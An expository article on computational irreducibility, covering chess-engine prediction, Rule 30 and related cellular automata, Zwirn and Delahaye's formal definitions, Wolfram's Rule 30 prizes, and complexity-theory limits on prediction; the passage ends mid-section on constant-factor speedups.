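# Computational irreducibility and the cost of predicting a fully specified system

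## What it means to know a system completely and still not know what it will do

A system is fully specified when someone knows its rule and starting state exactly, and these determine everything it will do. Computer programs are everyday examples, as are many idealised models in mathematics and physics. A person can know all this about a system and still not know what it will do. To learn its state after a million steps, they may have to work out all million steps. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software developer, used the term computational irreducibility for cases where no method takes less computation. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed one way to predict a system with less computation, which is to skip the steps, treat the system as pursuing a goal, and predict that it will reach that goal.

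Stockfish is a strong open-source chess engine, and the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) uses a version of it to compare processors. SPEC's *706.stockfish_r* describes how the program searches the tree of continuations from a position, follows interesting lines further, drops doubtful ones, and scores the positions it reaches, using a neural network in close cases. It examines several million positions a second. One of the test positions comes from the 2018 World Championship match. Eight pieces are left, Magnus Carlsen has just blundered, and Fabiano Caruana has a win that he did not find. Someone who has the code, the network and this position knows precisely how the engine will choose its move, but not which move it will choose. To find the move from the code, they must carry out the search, on a computer or (in principle) with a pencil. A strong player might guess the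 move correctly, but by using their knowledge of chess rather than the code.

The example works only if the specification is complete. When Stockfish runs on several processor threads at once, the order of operations varies between runs, so the engine can choose different moves in the same position. SPEC therefore allows only one thread. It also stops the search at a set depth and fixes the amount of memory for storing positions already visited, because stored information can lead the engine to search further. With these settings, the engine returns the same move every time, but a person with the code is no better able to predict that move than before.

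### Chaos, chance and the cost of calculating

Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic picture of perfect prediction in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture of 1795. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body. Nothing would be uncertain to it, and the future would be as present to it as the past. Readers tend to remember what this intelligence, now called Laplace's demon, knows and to forget that Laplace also required it to be "sufficiently vast to submit this data to analysis". The chess case concerns a bounded predictor, which has the knowledge but a fixed limit on how much computation it may use.

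Laplace's own example shows how much work prediction can take. Edmond Halley recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as a single comet, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. To predict the date of its closest approach to the sun, Alexis Clairaut had to work out how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path. His answer, the beginning of April 1759, took what Laplace calls "immense calculations".

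*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) distinguishes the unpredictability that comes from computing time from chaos, which people often use to explain failures of prediction. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states lead to very different later ones, so a long-range forecast would need the starting state to infinite precision. The engine's position is already known exactly, because every piece stands on a definite square, so a better measurement would add nothing.

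Chance is not involved either. If nature contained truly random events, even a complete account of the present would leave the future open, whereas the engine's next move is already settled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, determinism and predictability are not logically connected for finite agents, since parts of a world without determinism could still be highly predictable. For example, about half of a million tosses of a truly random coin would predictably come up heads, even though nobody could forecast the next toss.

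### Rule 30

Cellular automata show that a program much smaller than a chess engine can also be hard to predict. A cellular automaton is an array of cells, each holding one of a few values. At every step, all the cells update at once according to the values nearby. John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam introduced the idea in the 1940s to simulate self-reproduction. In the simplest family, the elementary cellular automata, the cells form a single row and each is 0 (white) or 1 (black). A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two immediate neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

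Rule 30 is the one that Wolfram made famous. Its update is

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right),

where OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. Written out in full, the rule is a table with eight entries:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

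The bottom line, 00011110, is the number 30 in binary, hence the name. From one black cell in an endless row of white ones, the first rows are:

```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

Anyone can check an entry by hand. For example, the middle cell of the third row is below three black cells, so its value is 1 XOR (1 OR 1) = 1 XOR 1 = 0.

Computing each row from the one before, as here, is simulation. Each step is easy, however long the simulation runs. Some regular stripes appear on the left of the growing triangle, but much of the rest looks random, and the column straight down the middle (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, ...) looks as irregular as a series of coin tosses. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) reports that the first billion cells of this column include 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones. For many years, software from Wolfram's company used Rule 30 to generate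 its random numbers. Yet the rule involves no chance, so anyone who starts from the same black cell will get the same billion cells.

### Machines, and how to count their steps

We need a standard definition of a method, and of how long it takes, to ask whether some other method could reach a cell of Rule 30 sooner. Alan Turing's machines provide one. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, a finite number of internal states, and a finite table. For each combination of state and symbol, the table lists what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. For example, a machine that adds one to a binary number starts at the last digit and moves left, turning each 1 into 0, until it reaches a 0 or a blank, where it writes 1 and halts. Given 1011, it changes the last three digits and leaves 1100.

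The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, though simple, can compute anything that any reasonable general model of computation can. Some Turing machines are also universal, meaning they can reproduce what any other Turing machine would do, given a description of that machine and its input. An ordinary computer is universal too, apart from its finite memory. Surprisingly, so is the elementary cellular automaton Rule 110, which Matthew Cook proved can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. Wolfram suspected the same of Rule 30, another elementary cellular automaton, but had no proof.

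Turing also showed that no algorithm can decide, for every machine, whether it will ever halt. That limit applies to questions about an unending future. Running a machine or an automaton for a million steps always shows what is on its tape or in its row at step one million, so the only issue there is how much computation that takes.

Computer scientists use O-notation to describe how the number of steps in a computation grows with the size n of the problem, ignoring constant factors. Formally, f(n) = O(g(n)) means that there are constants c and n₀ such that f(n) is at most c·g(n) for every n greater than n₀. In Rule 30, the row at step k has 2k + 1 cells that might be black, so reaching step n takes 3 + 5 + ... + (2n + 1) = n² + 2n cell updates, or about a trillion updates for a million steps. Since n² + 2n never exceeds 3n², the number of updates is O(n²).

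Constant factors can be ignored because a computer twice as fast halves the waiting time for Rule 30 and for everything else. MathWorld's *Computational Irreducibility* notes that faster hardware is no shortcut. The type of machine matters somewhat more. To check whether a word of length n is a palindrome, a one-tape Turing machine needs on the order of n² steps, while a two-tape machine needs on the order of n. But Zwirn and Delahaye explain that this gap is limited, because a one-tape machine can always match a machine with more tapes in roughly the square of its time.

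A shortcut is a way to answer a question about a later state with substantially less computation than simulation takes. Some close relatives of Rule 30 have shortcuts. With 0 and 1 as numbers, and p, q and r for the left, centre and right cells, Rule 30 is the remainder of p + q + r + qr on division by 2. Without the product qr, it becomes Rule 150, whose pattern is regular and nested. In the column next to the centre of that pattern, the cell at step n is black exactly when n + 1, written in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros. At step one million the cell is white, because the 20-digit binary form of 1,000,001 ends in no zeros. The work for this method grows like log n, while simulating up to step one million would again have taken about a trillion updates. Rule 90, which is left XOR right, has a formula too. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026)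 derives its cells from the odd and even entries of Pascal's triangle.

Nobody has found such a formula for the centre column of Rule 30. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for determining whether computing the nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps, a much weaker bound than the n² steps of direct simulation. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods* addresses the question but gives no lower bound. The claim that Rule 30 has no shortcut is therefore still a conjecture, backed by decades of failed attempts to find one.

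### Short descriptions that take long to unfold

It is tempting to think that something with a simple description must be simple to work out. Two measures pull these ideas apart. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols s is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine U:

K(s) = min { length of p : U(p) = s }.

A string that repeats "01" a thousand times has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A typical record of two thousand coin tosses has a complexity of about two thousand bits, because no program much shorter than the record can print it. Most strings are like this, and fewer than one in a thousand of any given length has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The choice of universal machine changes these complexities by at most a constant, because a fixed program can translate instructions for one machine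 into instructions for another.

Charles Bennett's logical depth instead measures time. In its simplest form, it is how long a string's shortest program takes to run. (The careful definition uses the fastest of the programs that are close to the shortest.) A random string is complex but shallow, because its shortest program contains the string and just prints it. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, finds the opposite combination, simple but deep, in chess endgame tables. An endgame table lists, for every legal position with a few pieces left, whether best play wins, draws or loses. The rules of chess determine the whole table, so a short program can generate it, but only with extensive computation.

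The centre column of Rule 30 looks like another object of this kind. Its first million cells can be computed from a one-line rule, a single black starting cell and the number 1,000,000, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny compared with the million bits needed to list them. But the obvious short program takes on the order of a trillion cell updates to produce them. Whether the cells are deep in the strict sense is an open question, because a much faster program that is almost as short may exist.

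A longer description can reduce the time a prediction takes. Wolfram has published the first million cells, and anyone with that file can look up the 700,000th without simulating anything. In Sunehag's example, a search procedure has to find the one string of n digits, all 0s and 1s, that a given test accepts. The string happens to be all 1s, and the procedure tries candidates in numerical order, so it makes 2ⁿ tests. If someone reveals the first k digits, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ tests remain, so each revealed digit halves the work. With n = 40, the full search takes about 1.1 trillion tests, and a ten-digit hint reduces that to about 1.1 billion.

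For any single cell, either "print 0" or "print 1" is a trivially fast program that gives the right answer, but it is useless to someone who does not already know which one is right. Claims about how much computation prediction takes therefore concern a single program that must give the right answer for every n.

### Three different questions

So far, "predicting the system" has mostly meant finding its exact state at step n, whether that is the whole row of the automaton or the engine's move. A prediction of the individual steps or exact states is a trajectory forecast. Often a person wants less, and some lesser questions about Rule 30 take very little computation. A cell more than n places from the centre must still be white at step n (MathWorld), because the pattern spreads by only one cell a step on each side. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86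 and 135*, works out the diagonal seven cells inside the right-hand edge, which repeats every 32 steps. Since one million is a multiple of 32, the cell there at step one million has the colour it had at the start, which is white. These repeats don't help predict the centre column, because it crosses onto a new diagonal at each step, and deeper diagonals take longer and longer to repeat, without limit.

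Other properties hold for all time and can be established only by proof, not by simulation. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) shows that from any start with a finite, nonzero number of black cells, no column ever settles permanently on one colour. Asking for less detail does not always make a question easier. Whether the centre column ever falls into a repeating pattern is a yes-or-no question, and it is still open. Wolfram's computations rule out a repeat beginning within the first billion steps, and Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic, but neither result settles whether a single column can.

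A further question is what result the system achieves. In chess, an outcome forecast predicts whether the engine wins, regardless of the moves that lead there. People often make such a forecast from knowing what the engine is for, with no idea of its next move. The engine's code alone does not determine the result, which also depends on the opponent's moves, so a full specification of the game must include the opponent's program.

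These questions may take different amounts of computation to answer, and the amount depends on what information the predictor already has. With an endgame table, the predictor can find out in a single lookup whether a position is won with best play, however long the winning line. Without one, it has to search through the possible moves.

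## Computational irreducibility: Wolfram's claim and attempts to define it

Wolfram believes that the failure to find a shortcut for Rule 30 has a general cause, and he set out the argument in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985). One can always calculate the behaviour of a physical system by simulating every step, but physicists usually look for a quicker method. For example, they can use a formula to find an idealised planet's position a thousand years from now without calculating its positions in between. According to Wolfram, a method like this works only when the predictor can carry out more sophisticated computations than the system does. But the people and computers making predictions are physical systems too. He argues that if a system can act as a general-purpose computer, no predictor can carry out more sophisticated computations than it can, so the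 system is computationally irreducible.

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram extended the claim to far more systems, based on his Principle of Computational Equivalence. The principle holds that almost all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple perform computations of equivalent sophistication. Rule 30, a turbulent river and a mathematician with a laptop would then be computationally equivalent, and the mathematician could not in general predict the other two faster than their behaviour unfolds. Irreducibility would be normal for anything that looks complicated, and a system that a formula can predict, such as the planet, would be an exception.

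The principle is a conjecture, which Wolfram supports mainly with decades of computer experiments on simple programs. He is also cautious about particular cases. The book illustrates irreducibility with three cellular automata. Two of them soon repeat, and he writes in the caption only that the third "appears to be" irreducible. He strongly suspects that Rule 30 is irreducible, and in a passage on free will at Wolfram Science he suspects the same of human thought.

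The principle is hard to test because "almost all" and "obviously simple" have no exact meaning. In the 1950s Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently proved that there are problems of intermediate sophistication, which no algorithm can solve but which are strictly easier than deciding whether a program halts. Wolfram can treat these as rare exceptions, but without a way to count processes, it is unclear how many exceptions would refute the principle.

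The principle also does not by itself establish irreducibility, because it concerns what systems can compute, while prediction depends on how fast they compute it. A universal system can run inefficient programs. Suppose that a universal cellular automaton runs a program that finds 2ⁿ by doubling n times. Someone who recognises the program can use repeated squaring instead, which takes far fewer multiplications, so this run has a shortcut even though the automaton is as powerful as any computer. The time hierarchy theorem of complexity theory rules out a method that greatly speeds up every program, but it leaves open which individual runs have shortcuts.

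### What Cook proved about Rule 110

Under Rule 110, a cell becomes white if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 000, and black otherwise. From many starting rows, the automaton develops a repeating background, across which small patterns travel at fixed speeds and collide. In a proof published in 2004, Cook used these patterns to build a cyclic tag system, a very simple kind of computer.

A cyclic tag system has a word made of 0s and 1s and a list of strings that it cycles through in order. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the word and, if that symbol was a 1, adds the current string to the end. If the list is 01, 1 and the starting word is 10, the word becomes 001, then 01, then 1. In Cook's construction, groups of travelling patterns represent the word and the list, and their collisions delete symbols and add strings. Cyclic tag systems can carry out any computation, so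 Rule 110 can too. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that it can do so efficiently.

Even simpler rules can combine to do the same. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, assigned Rule 36 to every third cell, Rule 37 to the cell on the right of each, and Rule 5 to the rest. On its own, each of these rules soon freezes or oscillates. Together they reproduce Rule 110 exactly, using three cells for each of its cells and three steps for each of its steps. So a predictor cannot establish that a system is "obviously simple" by checking that each part is simple on its own.

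Cook's theorem establishes that Rule 110 is universal. As Wolfram points out, universality guarantees only that a suitable starting row exists for any given computation. It implies nothing about a particular starting row, or about how long a particular result takes to compute. For example, Rule 110 stays white forever if it starts from an all-white row, so anyone can give its state at step one trillion immediately. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) infers from Rule 110's universality that computing a cell in row N requires simulating every row before it, but this does not follow.

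### Rule 90 has a formula and Rule 30 does not

Rule 90, in which each new cell is the XOR of its left and right neighbours, is a good example of what a full shortcut looks like. Start from one black cell at position 0. Because XOR is addition that keeps track only of odd and even, the rows reproduce Pascal's triangle with each number replaced by its parity. The cell at position x and step t is black exactly when the binomial coefficient

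C(t, (t + x)/2)

is odd. Cells for which t + x is odd are white, as are those more than t places from the centre. For t = 8 the coefficients are 1, 8, 28, 56, 70, 56, 28, 8, 1. Only the two 1s are odd, so row 8 has just two black cells, at positions −8 and 8. We can write this row down at once, without the seven rows between it and the start.

The coefficients become enormous for large t, but there is no need to calculate them to find out whether they are odd. Édouard Lucas proved that C(t, k) is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1. For example, the cell 48,576 places to the right of centre at step one million has k = 524,288, which in binary is a 1 followed by nineteen zeros. One million also has twenty binary digits and starts with a 1, so the cell is black.

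The formula exists because Rule 90 is additive, which means that running two starting rows separately and XORing the results gives the same answer as XORing the rows first and running the combined row. Therefore, 2ᵏ steps of Rule 90 have the same form as one step, except that each cell becomes the XOR of the cells 2ᵏ places to its left and right. One million is a sum of seven powers of 2, so seven such jumps cover a million steps for any starting row.

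Rule 30 is not additive, so the method of jumping ahead does not work for it. It turns 010 and 001 each into a black cell. An additive rule would therefore turn their XOR, 011, into the XOR of two black cells, which is white, but Rule 30 turns 011 into a black cell. Formulas exist for single diagonals of the Rule 30 pattern. On the diagonal seven cells inside the right-hand edge, Nersissian shows that the cell at step n is black exactly when an odd number of C(n + 10, 14), C(n + 1, 9) and C(n, 16) are odd. But the centre column moves to a different diagonal at each step, so it needs a new formula each time, and Nersissian stresses that the work of finding a formula is separate from the work of using it.

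Wolfram has searched the centre column for regularities with statistical tests and neural networks, and found none that helps predict it. One of his own examples, though, shows that a shortcut can be hard to spot. It lists the powers of 3 in base 6, one under another. Each new digit is half the digit above and to the right, rounded down, plus 3 if the digit directly above is odd. For example, 43 (27 in decimal) becomes 213 (81 in decimal). This is a cellular automaton with six colours, and its pattern looks complicated. Someone who had only the rule might simulate it for years before noticing that row n is 3ⁿ, which repeated squaring computes in about log n multiplications.

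### From a slogan to a definition

People usually describe irreducibility by saying that no formula gives step n directly. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, objects that this has no precise meaning until someone specifies which operations a formula may contain. Without such a restriction, "run Rule 30 for n steps" could count as a formula. Complexity theorists already had exact ways to ask how much computation a task needs. In a 2002 review of Wolfram's book, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson used standard techniques from his field to answer some of the book's questions about complexity.

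Another objection is that irreducibility depends on how one describes a system. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) discusses work by Reisinger and colleagues, who took a game whose rules allow a shortcut and re-described it so that it appeared irreducible. But if translating between the two descriptions takes little work, a shortcut for one is also a shortcut for the other. The re-described game then only looks irreducible, as the powers of 3 do in base 6. The objection is a good reason not to judge irreducibility by appearance, but it does not show that irreducibility itself depends on the description.

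Zwirn and Delahaye tried to define computational irreducibility exactly. They began with Wolfram's idea that the only way to reach state n is through all the states before it, and found this too strict. For example, a program could run Rule 30 with black and white swapped, then swap them back at the end. It would never pass through the automaton's actual rows, but it would not be a shortcut. A good definition has to count this as following approximately the same path, and the difficulty is defining "approximately".

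Researchers have considered using Kolmogorov complexity to define irreducibility, so that an automaton would be irreducible if its nth row were always at least about as complex as the number n. But an automaton that just adds a black cell at each end of a black bar passes this test, because the length of its nth row encodes n. Requiring the row to be much more complex than n wouldn't work either, because for any cellular automaton a fixed program can compute the nth row from n, so the row's complexity never exceeds that of n by more than a constant.

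Logical depth seems more promising because it measures running time, and a row of an irreducible automaton should take a long time to produce. Zwirn and Delahaye considered requiring depth to increase at every step, then relaxed this to requiring depth of order n² for infinitely many n, because depth might occasionally drop. Both versions fail for any system whose answer is a single bit, such as a cell of Rule 30's centre column. Depth allows a different program for each n, so either "print 0" or "print 1" always gives the correct answer.

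This suggests defining irreducibility by speed. An automaton is irreducible if no Turing machine computes every row in substantially fewer steps than simulation takes. Zwirn and Delahaye noticed that some automata with very simple behaviour would qualify. Under Rule 2, a single black cell moves one place to the left at each step. Simulating this up to row n takes about n steps, and no method can be much faster, because just writing down row n, including the white cells between the black cell and the centre, also takes about n steps. They therefore considered only automata whose simulation takes about n² steps. They still found speed insufficient, because a program might compute row n by a completely different method that was just as slow, and they wanted irreducibility to mean that there is no other method. The distinction matters little for a bounded predictor, which gains nothing from a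 different method that saves no time.

### Machines that pass through every state

Their final definition covers any function f that assigns a whole number f(n) to each whole number n, such as the row or the centre cell of an automaton at step n. It has three parts.

An enumerating machine for f is a Turing machine that takes n and writes f(1), f(2), ..., f(n) in order. Let E(n) be the time the fastest such machine takes, ignoring constant factors.

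A machine M approximates an enumerating machine if, while computing its answer, it writes data r₁, r₂, ..., rₙ from which one fixed helper program P can quickly compute f(1), f(2), ..., f(n). In the original version, "quickly" means in negligible time compared with E(n)/n, the enumerating machine's average time per state.

The function f is irreducible if every Turing machine that computes f(n) for all n is an approximation of an enumerating machine. This means that every such machine computes all the earlier states, or data from which they are easy to recover, before it computes f(n).

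The word "negligible" causes a problem. For Rule 30, E(n)/n is about n steps, and swapping the colours of a row also takes about n steps. Under a strict reading of the original definition, the colour-swapping program therefore does not count as an approximation, which disqualifies Rule 30. Zwirn revised the definition in 2013, after Serge Grigorieff gave him a counterexample to the first version. The helper may now take up to a constant multiple of the average time per state on the fastest machine of any kind. Zwirn notes that a smaller allowance would be impossible for automata like these, because the helper needs about n steps just to write out a row.

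Zwirn also distinguished two strengths of irreducibility. Inserting a 1 after each value of an irreducible function makes half of the new sequence trivial to predict, but the other half is as hard as before. He calls a function strongly irreducible if every method must follow the path for every n, and irreducible if it must do so for infinitely many n.

The main theorem is that no machine can compute a strongly irreducible function f faster than the fastest enumerating machine, except by a constant factor. By definition, any machine M that computes f(n) for every n produces the data r₁, ..., rₙ along the way. A new machine can therefore run M, pausing after each rᵢ to compute f(i) using P and write it down. This new machine enumerates f, so it needs at least about E(n) steps. For running times that grow in a regular way, the pauses add at most a constant multiple of M's own time, so M must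 take at least a fixed fraction of E(n).

Most of the result comes from the definition, which assumes that every method contains a hidden enumeration. The theorem adds that extracting the enumeration takes little computation. It connects Wolfram's two intuitions by showing that if there is no other path, there is no faster one. It does not provide a way to show that a particular system has no other path.

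The theorem also makes the definition very easy to fail, because any speedup that keeps growing with n is enough. An ordinary computer can work out in advance how every possible short stretch of cells evolves over several steps, then look up the results instead of updating each cell. If the length of the stretches grows like log n, the speedup grows too. Wolfram does not doubt that regularities in the Rule 30 pattern can bring the work for the centre column below n². If a Turing machine can achieve even a small speedup of this kind for whole rows, Rule 30 is not irreducible in Zwirn and Delahaye's sense. Yet log n is only about 20 at a million steps, so such a speedup would hardly make Rule 30 predictable.

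### The candidates

Zwirn and Delahaye left it as an open problem to prove that an explicit function is irreducible. They listed several candidates: 2ⁿ written in base 10, n!, the nth prime number, the logistic map, Rule 30 and Rule 110. Known methods rule out the first three.

An enumerating machine for 2ⁿ must write out every earlier power. For n = 1,000,000, that is about 150 billion digits, while the answer has 301,030. Repeated squaring skips almost all the earlier powers and needs 19 squarings and 6 doublings. Fast multiplication methods, known since 1971, multiply two m-digit numbers in slightly more than m steps, so the total work of repeated squaring grows only slightly faster than n, while enumeration grows like n². Zwirn and Delahaye's own theorem therefore implies that 2ⁿ cannot be irreducible.

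The factorial fails in a similar way. One can multiply the numbers in pairs, then keep multiplying the results in pairs, instead of multiplying by each number in turn. For 8! this gives 2, 12, 30 and 56, then 24 and 1,680, and finally 40,320. The calculation never produces 3!, 5!, 6! or 7!. Most of its multiplications involve short numbers, and fast multiplication methods work well on the few long ones, so for large n it takes far less time than writing out all the earlier factorials.

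We can count primes without finding them all. To count the primes up to 100, we start with 100 numbers and subtract the multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7. We then add back the numbers subtracted twice, such as the multiples of 6, and continue correcting in this way. This leaves 22 numbers. These include 1, which is not prime, and leave out 2, 3, 5 and 7, which are, so there are 22 − 1 + 4 = 25 primes up to 100. The largest is 97, because 98, 99 and 100 are not prime, so 97 is the 25th prime. The calculation identified only five of the 25. In 1987 Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko published a far more sophisticated method that counts the primes up to x in roughly √x steps. By using it repeatedly to narrow the range, we can find the nth prime in much less time than it takes to list n primes.

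The logistic map is the rule that replaces x by 4x(1 − x), and the list specifies "a limited number of digits". If this means rounding every state to ten decimal places, for example, there are only about ten billion possible states, so the sequence must eventually repeat, and a fixed program can store the repeating part. If it means only that the starting value has few digits, the number of digits doubles at each step: 0.3 leads to 0.84, 0.5376 and 0.99434496. Writing the last state then takes about as long as writing all the earlier ones together, so a shortcut can save little time.

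In 2013 Zwirn acknowledged that a machine computing 3ⁿ or n! need not pass through all the earlier values, and proposed new candidates. By 2023 he no longer listed powers, factorials or primes. His examples were Rule 110, Langton's ant, and functions based on the Game of Life, the decimals of an irrational number, and formal languages.

Some of these have problems too. Langton's ant walks on a grid, turning right on black squares and left on white ones, and changes the colour of each square as it leaves. From a blank grid it wanders for about 10,000 steps and then builds a straight track, repeating the same 104 moves for ever. Nobody has proved that it eventually builds such a track from every finite starting pattern. For the blank grid, though, a finite simulation proves that it does, and we can then find the ant's position at any later step by dividing by 104.

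The language candidate counts how many of the first n strings of 0s and 1s belong to some set, where a program can decide whether any given string belongs. Zwirn suggests that in general one has to check the strings one by one. This can be true at most for suitably chosen sets. If the set contains every string, the answer is n, and if it consists of the binary numerals of the primes, the problem is prime counting again.

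The Game of Life is a two-dimensional automaton in which a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell survives if it has two or three. Zwirn numbers all the starting patterns and defines a function that counts how many of the first n are still alive after n steps. Many small patterns soon stop changing or begin to repeat, so there is no need to simulate them for all n steps, but nobody knows how to find the count without examining the patterns.

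The decimals example shows most clearly why the path might matter. Its first value is the first decimal of an irrational number, and each later value is the number formed by the next block of decimals, whose length is the previous value. For π, the values begin 1, 4, 1592, and the fourth has about 1,592 digits. It is hard to see how anyone could find where a block begins without the earlier values. But the blocks lengthen so quickly that the last one takes nearly all the time, so having to compute the earlier ones adds almost none. Zwirn concludes that proofs for these functions are out of reach at present, and that whether any function is computationally irreducible in his sense is an open problem.

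### The Rule 30 prizes in late 2026

In 2019, Wolfram offered prizes of $10,000 each for answers to three questions about the centre column of Rule 30. Problem 1 is whether the column ever becomes periodic, Problem 2 is whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and Problem 3 is whether computing the nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps. *Rule 30*, a page from Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, a project on these and related problems, listed all three as open in October 2026. Das (2022) claimed in *Rule 30* to have solved Problem 1, but Condrey still treated it as unsolved in September 2026.

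Condrey proved that no column settles on one colour, which rules out the simplest way the centre column could repeat. He also found that if all the black cells in the starting row are within w places of the centre, the centre cell can keep its first colour for at most w + 2 rows, counting the starting row. No similar limit exists for the next case, a column that alternates between black and white. For any number N, some starting row about N cells wide makes the centre cell alternate for N steps, so ruling out eventual alternation will require a different argument.

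For Problem 2, if the starting row is chosen uniformly at random, the centre cell is equally likely to be black or white at any given step. Its colour at step t depends on the starting cells up to t places away on either side. Changing the leftmost of these always changes the result, because Rule 30 XORs the left-hand cell with a function of the other two. Half of the possible starting rows therefore make the centre cell black and half make it white. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) points out that this implies nothing about the column that grows from a single black cell, because that column is one fixed sequence.

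Problem 3 comes closest to the question of irreducibility, but solving it might not settle that question. Wolfram calls the threshold of n steps "somewhat arbitrary". Direct simulation takes about n² steps, so a method taking n^1.5 would be a real shortcut, a thousand times faster at a million steps, yet still consistent with a "yes" to Problem 3. The announcement also gives two conflicting versions of the problem. In words, Wolfram asks whether any method takes less than order n. In the formal version, he asks whether any method takes at most order n, so a method taking exactly n steps would count as a shortcut only in that version.

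Wolfram knows of no method whose work grows like a power of n below 2. He also lists, as still to be found, even a proof that the work must grow at least as fast as log n, which is roughly the time needed to read the digits of n. Problem 1 is relevant because if the column eventually repeats, a program could store the repeating block and find any later cell in about log n steps. Nobody has yet ruled out such repetition.

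## What complexity theory proves about predicting a program faster than it runs

Nobody has been able to prove that Rule 30 lacks a shortcut, but mathematicians have proved strong limits on prediction for all programs taken together. The oldest of these results, Turing's halting theorem, is the wrong one to cite for most practical predictions, although popular accounts often use it to explain why a deterministic system can be unpredictable.

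### What the halting problem leaves open

Turing's theorem shows that no single method can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. The answer may still be easy to find for a particular program. It is obvious for a program that counts down from ten and then stops, or for one that repeats the same instruction forever, and it has been proved for many less obvious cases. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) argues in *Setting the Demons Loose* that the theorem excludes only a universal algorithm, and that scientists could still have many methods that each work for a broad class of systems.

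The theorem can apply to a system with one fixed rule if its starting states can encode programs. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every starting row of Rule 110, whether a given pattern of cells will ever appear. This doesn't rule out finding the answer for a particular row.

Simulating a program for a fixed number of steps always gives an answer, so the only question is how much computation it takes. Diagonalisation, the construction behind Turing's proof, can be adapted to questions of this kind.

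### A program that does the opposite of what its predictor reports

Suppose that someone has written a general predictor P for programs that answer yes or no. Given the text of a program and an input, P reports the answer that the program will give. It is always right, and it always finishes before the program does. We can then write a new program D, which takes the text of a program d as its input and works as follows:

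1. D runs P to find out what d would answer if its input were its own text.
2. If P reports yes, D answers no. If P reports no, D answers yes.

When D is given its own text as input, it first runs P to predict its own answer on that input. D then outputs the opposite of P's prediction, so P is wrong whether it predicts yes or no. Therefore, no such predictor can exist.

The argument depends on P finishing first. If P instead simulates whatever program it receives, D starts P, which starts simulating D, which starts a simulated P, and so on for ever. D never produces an output, so P has made no false prediction. A general predictor is therefore possible if it is allowed to be slow.

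Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, describe a result by the physicist Seth Lloyd, who used it in an argument about free will. Lloyd considered programs that answer yes or no, called deciders, with a time limit T. A single program can predict all of them by simulating any given decider for T steps and checking whether it has answered. But Lloyd showed that any general method for finding out whether a decider answers within time T, and what it answers, must sometimes take longer than T. If the method were always quick enough, a decider could run it on itself and still have time to do the opposite of what it predicted.

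Lloyd's result rules out only a prediction method that is both fast and right for every decider and every input. Some deciders, such as one that answers yes to everything, are always predictable, and every decider is predictable some of the time.

### How much faster a general method could be

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in the 1960s, makes the same idea quantitative. Zwirn and Delahaye use a version for Turing machines with two tapes. If f(n) is any ordinary function larger than n, and g(n) is any function that grows faster than log n, then these machines can solve some problems in O(f(n)g(n)) steps but not in O(f(n)) steps. For example, they can solve some problems in O(n² log² n) steps but not in O(n²).

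In the proof of the theorem, D takes an input of length n, simulates the program described in it for about f(n) steps, and gives the opposite answer if the program finishes in that time. Every program that runs in O(f(n)) steps therefore gives a different answer from D on at least one input. D itself needs slightly more than f(n) steps, because it has to keep looking up the simulated program's instructions. The factor g(n) covers this overhead.

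Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a factor of about log² n across all the programs it can run. When n is a million, log² n is about 400. The theorem needs no unproved assumptions, but it covers all the machine's inputs at once, and the inputs that make it true may be strange programs like D, which nobody would otherwise run.

Slow cases can be common. Michael Rabin proved in 1960 that for any computable time limit, there is a yes-or-no problem that every correct program takes longer than the limit to solve on all but finitely many inputs. But Rabin used diagonalisation to construct such problems specifically to be slow, and no one has shown that computing the centre column of Rule 30 is hard in the same way.

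Diagonalisation can also produce problems that have no fastest program. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that for some problems, whatever program you use, there is another that takes at most about the logarithm of its running time on all but finitely many inputs. That program can be improved in the same way, and so on without end. A definition of irreducibility that refers to the fastest machine, as Zwirn and Delahaye's does, has no clear meaning for such a problem.

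### Constant factors, stored answers and repeated patterns

These theorems ignore constant factors because, if a Turing machine solves a problem in f(n) steps, then for any ε > 0 another can solve it in εf(n) + n steps. The second machine uses a larger alphabet, in which each symbol stands for a block of the original tape, so one of its steps replaces many of the original's. If the original machine uses two symbols and each block covers ten squares, the second needs 1,024 symbols and a much longer table of instructions.

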